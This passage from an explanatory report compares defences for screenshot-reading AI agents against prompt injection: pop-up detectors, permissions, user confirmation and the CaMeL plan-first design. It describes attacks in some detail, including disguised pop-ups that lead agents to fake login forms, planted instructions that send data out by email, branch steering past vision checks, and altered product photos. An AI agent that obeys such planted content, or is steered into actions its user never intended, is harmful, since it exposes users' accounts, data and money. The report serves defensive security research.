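DeAction's main drawback was the time it added, about 7 of the 28 seconds that an average step took. It flagged 16% of steps, and the agents corrected 78% of those. On a separate set of actions that people had labelled, the best version caught 77% of the misaligned ones, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. It missed some actions because the instructions behind them were well disguised, and others because it misjudged what a click at a given point on the screen would do.

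### The same defences against the same attacks

SnapGuard, WARD, worked examples and DeAction all did well in their developers' tests, but those tests used different attacks. In AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues tested all four on the same set of pages, imitating ten real websites. Each page had a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a harmful destination that the screen didn't show.

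The study's three levels of harm are diversion (reaching the attacker's page), engagement (doing something there) and compromise (typing into a fake login form, granting a permission or requesting a file). These levels help show what stopped an attack. With no defence, the browser-use agent always reached the attacker's page when there was one, but in about 15% of runs it did nothing there. If researchers measured only compromise, they might credit a defence for stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

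The next table shows compromise rates for fixed attacks, which the researchers did not adjust to any defence. Each rate comes from 540 runs. The last column shows how many of 60 harmless runs set off an alarm, first for the browser-use agent and then for the computer-use agent.

| Defence | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% | – |
| Warnings (three versions) | 89.4–93.7% | 96.5–98.7% | – |
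| Worked examples | 90.9% | 36.9% | – |
| WARD (larger version) | 87.0% | 91.5% | 0 and 0 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 24.3% | 0 and 0 |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 60.9% | 43 and 5 |

WARD performed perfectly on VPI-Bench's pop-ups but was almost useless on these pop-ups. VPI-Bench's state the malicious task openly, while these contain only text that could appear on a legitimate website, so a detector that has learned to spot suspicious requests finds little to flag.

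SnapGuard has the best figures in the table, but they may owe more to how plain the screenshots were than to its ability to detect attacks. Nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check, and on the browser-use agent's pages, plain borders around the screenshot pushed the score below the threshold. The same pop-up on a busier page might have gone undetected. With the computer-use agent, SnapGuard usually intervened only after the agent had reached the attacker's page, which was nearly empty.

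DeAction blocked pop-ups that offered something unrelated to the task, such as notifications or a browser extension. Its 43 false alarms in 60 harmless runs would make it unusable, but the test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. Zhang and colleagues replaced its guard with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and Ning and colleagues had found that the slower analysis gets notably worse with a weaker model. The test also ended each run at the first blocked action, whereas in normal use the agent could have tried again, and some of those false alarms would have caused only a few seconds' delay.

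Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their own attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but this is less impressive than it looks because it had trained on those attacks. It also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser-use agent and 38.9% for the computer-use agent, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned mainly that pop-ups are bad, and a simple pop-up blocker might work nearly as well.

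Every defence in the main comparison failed most of the time against attackers who knew which one was in place.

Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the compromise rates probably overstate the danger to someone using a leading commercial model. The detectors' failures are likely to apply more widely, because WARD and SnapGuard check the page, and a page that gets past them will do so whichever model the agent uses.

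### Permissions and confirmation

Permissions limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A user could run a shopping agent in a browser that isn't signed in to their email and give it a payment card with a $50 limit. Neither measure depends on recognising an attack, so both limit the damage whether the attacker used pixels, words or a flattering photo. They also restrict what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes on his blog, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues accept this trade-off and describe agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

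OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, gives similar advice in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It recommends giving an agent no more autonomy than its job needs, keeping detailed logs, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that these precautions matter because an agent with overly broad permissions can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person probably wouldn't approve.

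Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email. A planted instruction can make it send private data in a message that looks normal.

Asking the user to confirm should catch some of these cases, but people don't always check carefully. Attackers can exploit people's trust in an agent to get them to approve something unsafe, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, and OWASP lists this among its ten risks. If the agent writes the summary that the user approves, a fooled agent will write a misleading one. Having ordinary software copy the item, seller and total from the checkout page would be safer. Frequent requests also wear people down, so a confirmation before each payment will probably get more attention than one before each click.

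### Fixing the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, gives a stronger guarantee than any detector, because text on a page can't add a step to the agent's plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He isn't entirely neutral, since CaMeL builds on a two-model design he proposed in 2023.

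One model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how this software labels data from untrusted sources so that security rules can account for its origin.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The plan is to read the invoice, find the amount and account number, and make the payment. If someone has hidden an instruction in the invoice to forward the user's emails, the agent won't forward them, because the plan has no such step. A forger could still change the account number. But the software records that the number came from a document and not from the user, so a rule can require confirmation before money goes to that account.

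According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test for agents that use text-based tools, and completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent. CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that when several agents protected by CaMeL work together, an instruction that reaches one can still influence what another does.

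CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that works from screenshots, because the agent normally has to see the screen to know where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee. At each branch, a separate vision model describes the screen, another check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the software follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

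This security lowers performance and uses almost twice as many tokens. The design reportedly keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from a test on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. The test counted a task as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan, the agent completed 28% of the tasks. Results depended mainly on the planning model, so they should improve as models get better at planning.

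An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but may be able to make the software follow one that the planner wrote for a different situation, by using false content on the screen to mislead the vision model. The researchers call this branch steering. For example, the agent might click an advert that it has mistaken for a cookie notice. The researchers tried checking the vision model's answers against the page's code and against a second model, and found attacks that got past both checks. CaMeL's rules about data are also hard to apply here. A rule can restrict a command to send an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen.

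A fixed plan has another advantage, which is that the user can read and approve it before the agent starts.

### When the agent buys the wrong lamp

All these defences are weaker when an attacker only wants the agent to choose one legitimate product over another. For example, an altered photo might make a shopping agent pass over a better lamp and buy a $38 one for a user who asked for a lamp under $40. The purchase still meets the user's request, whereas opening a terminal would clearly be wrong. Ning and colleagues say that an aligned action doesn't have to be the best one, so DeAction would probably approve the purchase. CaMeL's plan would include a step to choose a lamp, and the attack would affect only the result of that step. Foerster and colleagues warn that advertisers, such as drug companies, could use branch steering to send agents to their own product pages.

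A single choice is also poor evidence of an attack. In Seip and Hein's shop, PRAC raised a product's chance of being chosen from 20.7% to 83.7%. Suppose one photo in a hundred is altered. When an agent picks a product, the probability that its photo is altered rises only from 1% to about 4%:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.837}{0.01 \times 0.837 + 0.99 \times 0.207} \approx 0.04$$

Suppose that an attack makes a shopping agent open a terminal 20% of the time, and that an agent that isn't under attack opens one in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. If one task in a hundred contains the attack, an agent that opens a terminal has a 95% chance of being under attack. A monitor can act on a signal that strong, but it can't block every purchase that has a 4% chance of being manipulated. A marketplace could do better, because it has data on thousands of choices and might notice a product that agents buy far more often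 than people do.

A separate program could help an individual user by ranking the same products without looking at the pictures. If the agent's choice ranked near the bottom, the program would ask the user to decide. It should rely on information that the seller can't freely rewrite, such as the price and the shop's own ratings, since Jiang and colleagues found that rewording a description swayed agents more than changing the photo. Showing the same pictures to a second model would be less useful. It might expose pixel changes that work on only one model, but all nine models in *Visual Persuasion* preferred the optimised photos.

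Purchase rules can limit a buyer's loss without detecting the attack. Suppose the user's lamp must cost under $40 and have at least four stars, and the cheapest one that qualifies costs $28. A manipulated agent could overspend by up to $12. If software also rejects anything more than 10% above the cheapest qualifying price, the limit drops to $2.80. Such rules work better for printer paper than for sofas, which buyers choose partly on looks. They also do little for other sellers, because a seller who alters a photo can still win every sale among qualifying lamps that cost between $28 and $30.80.
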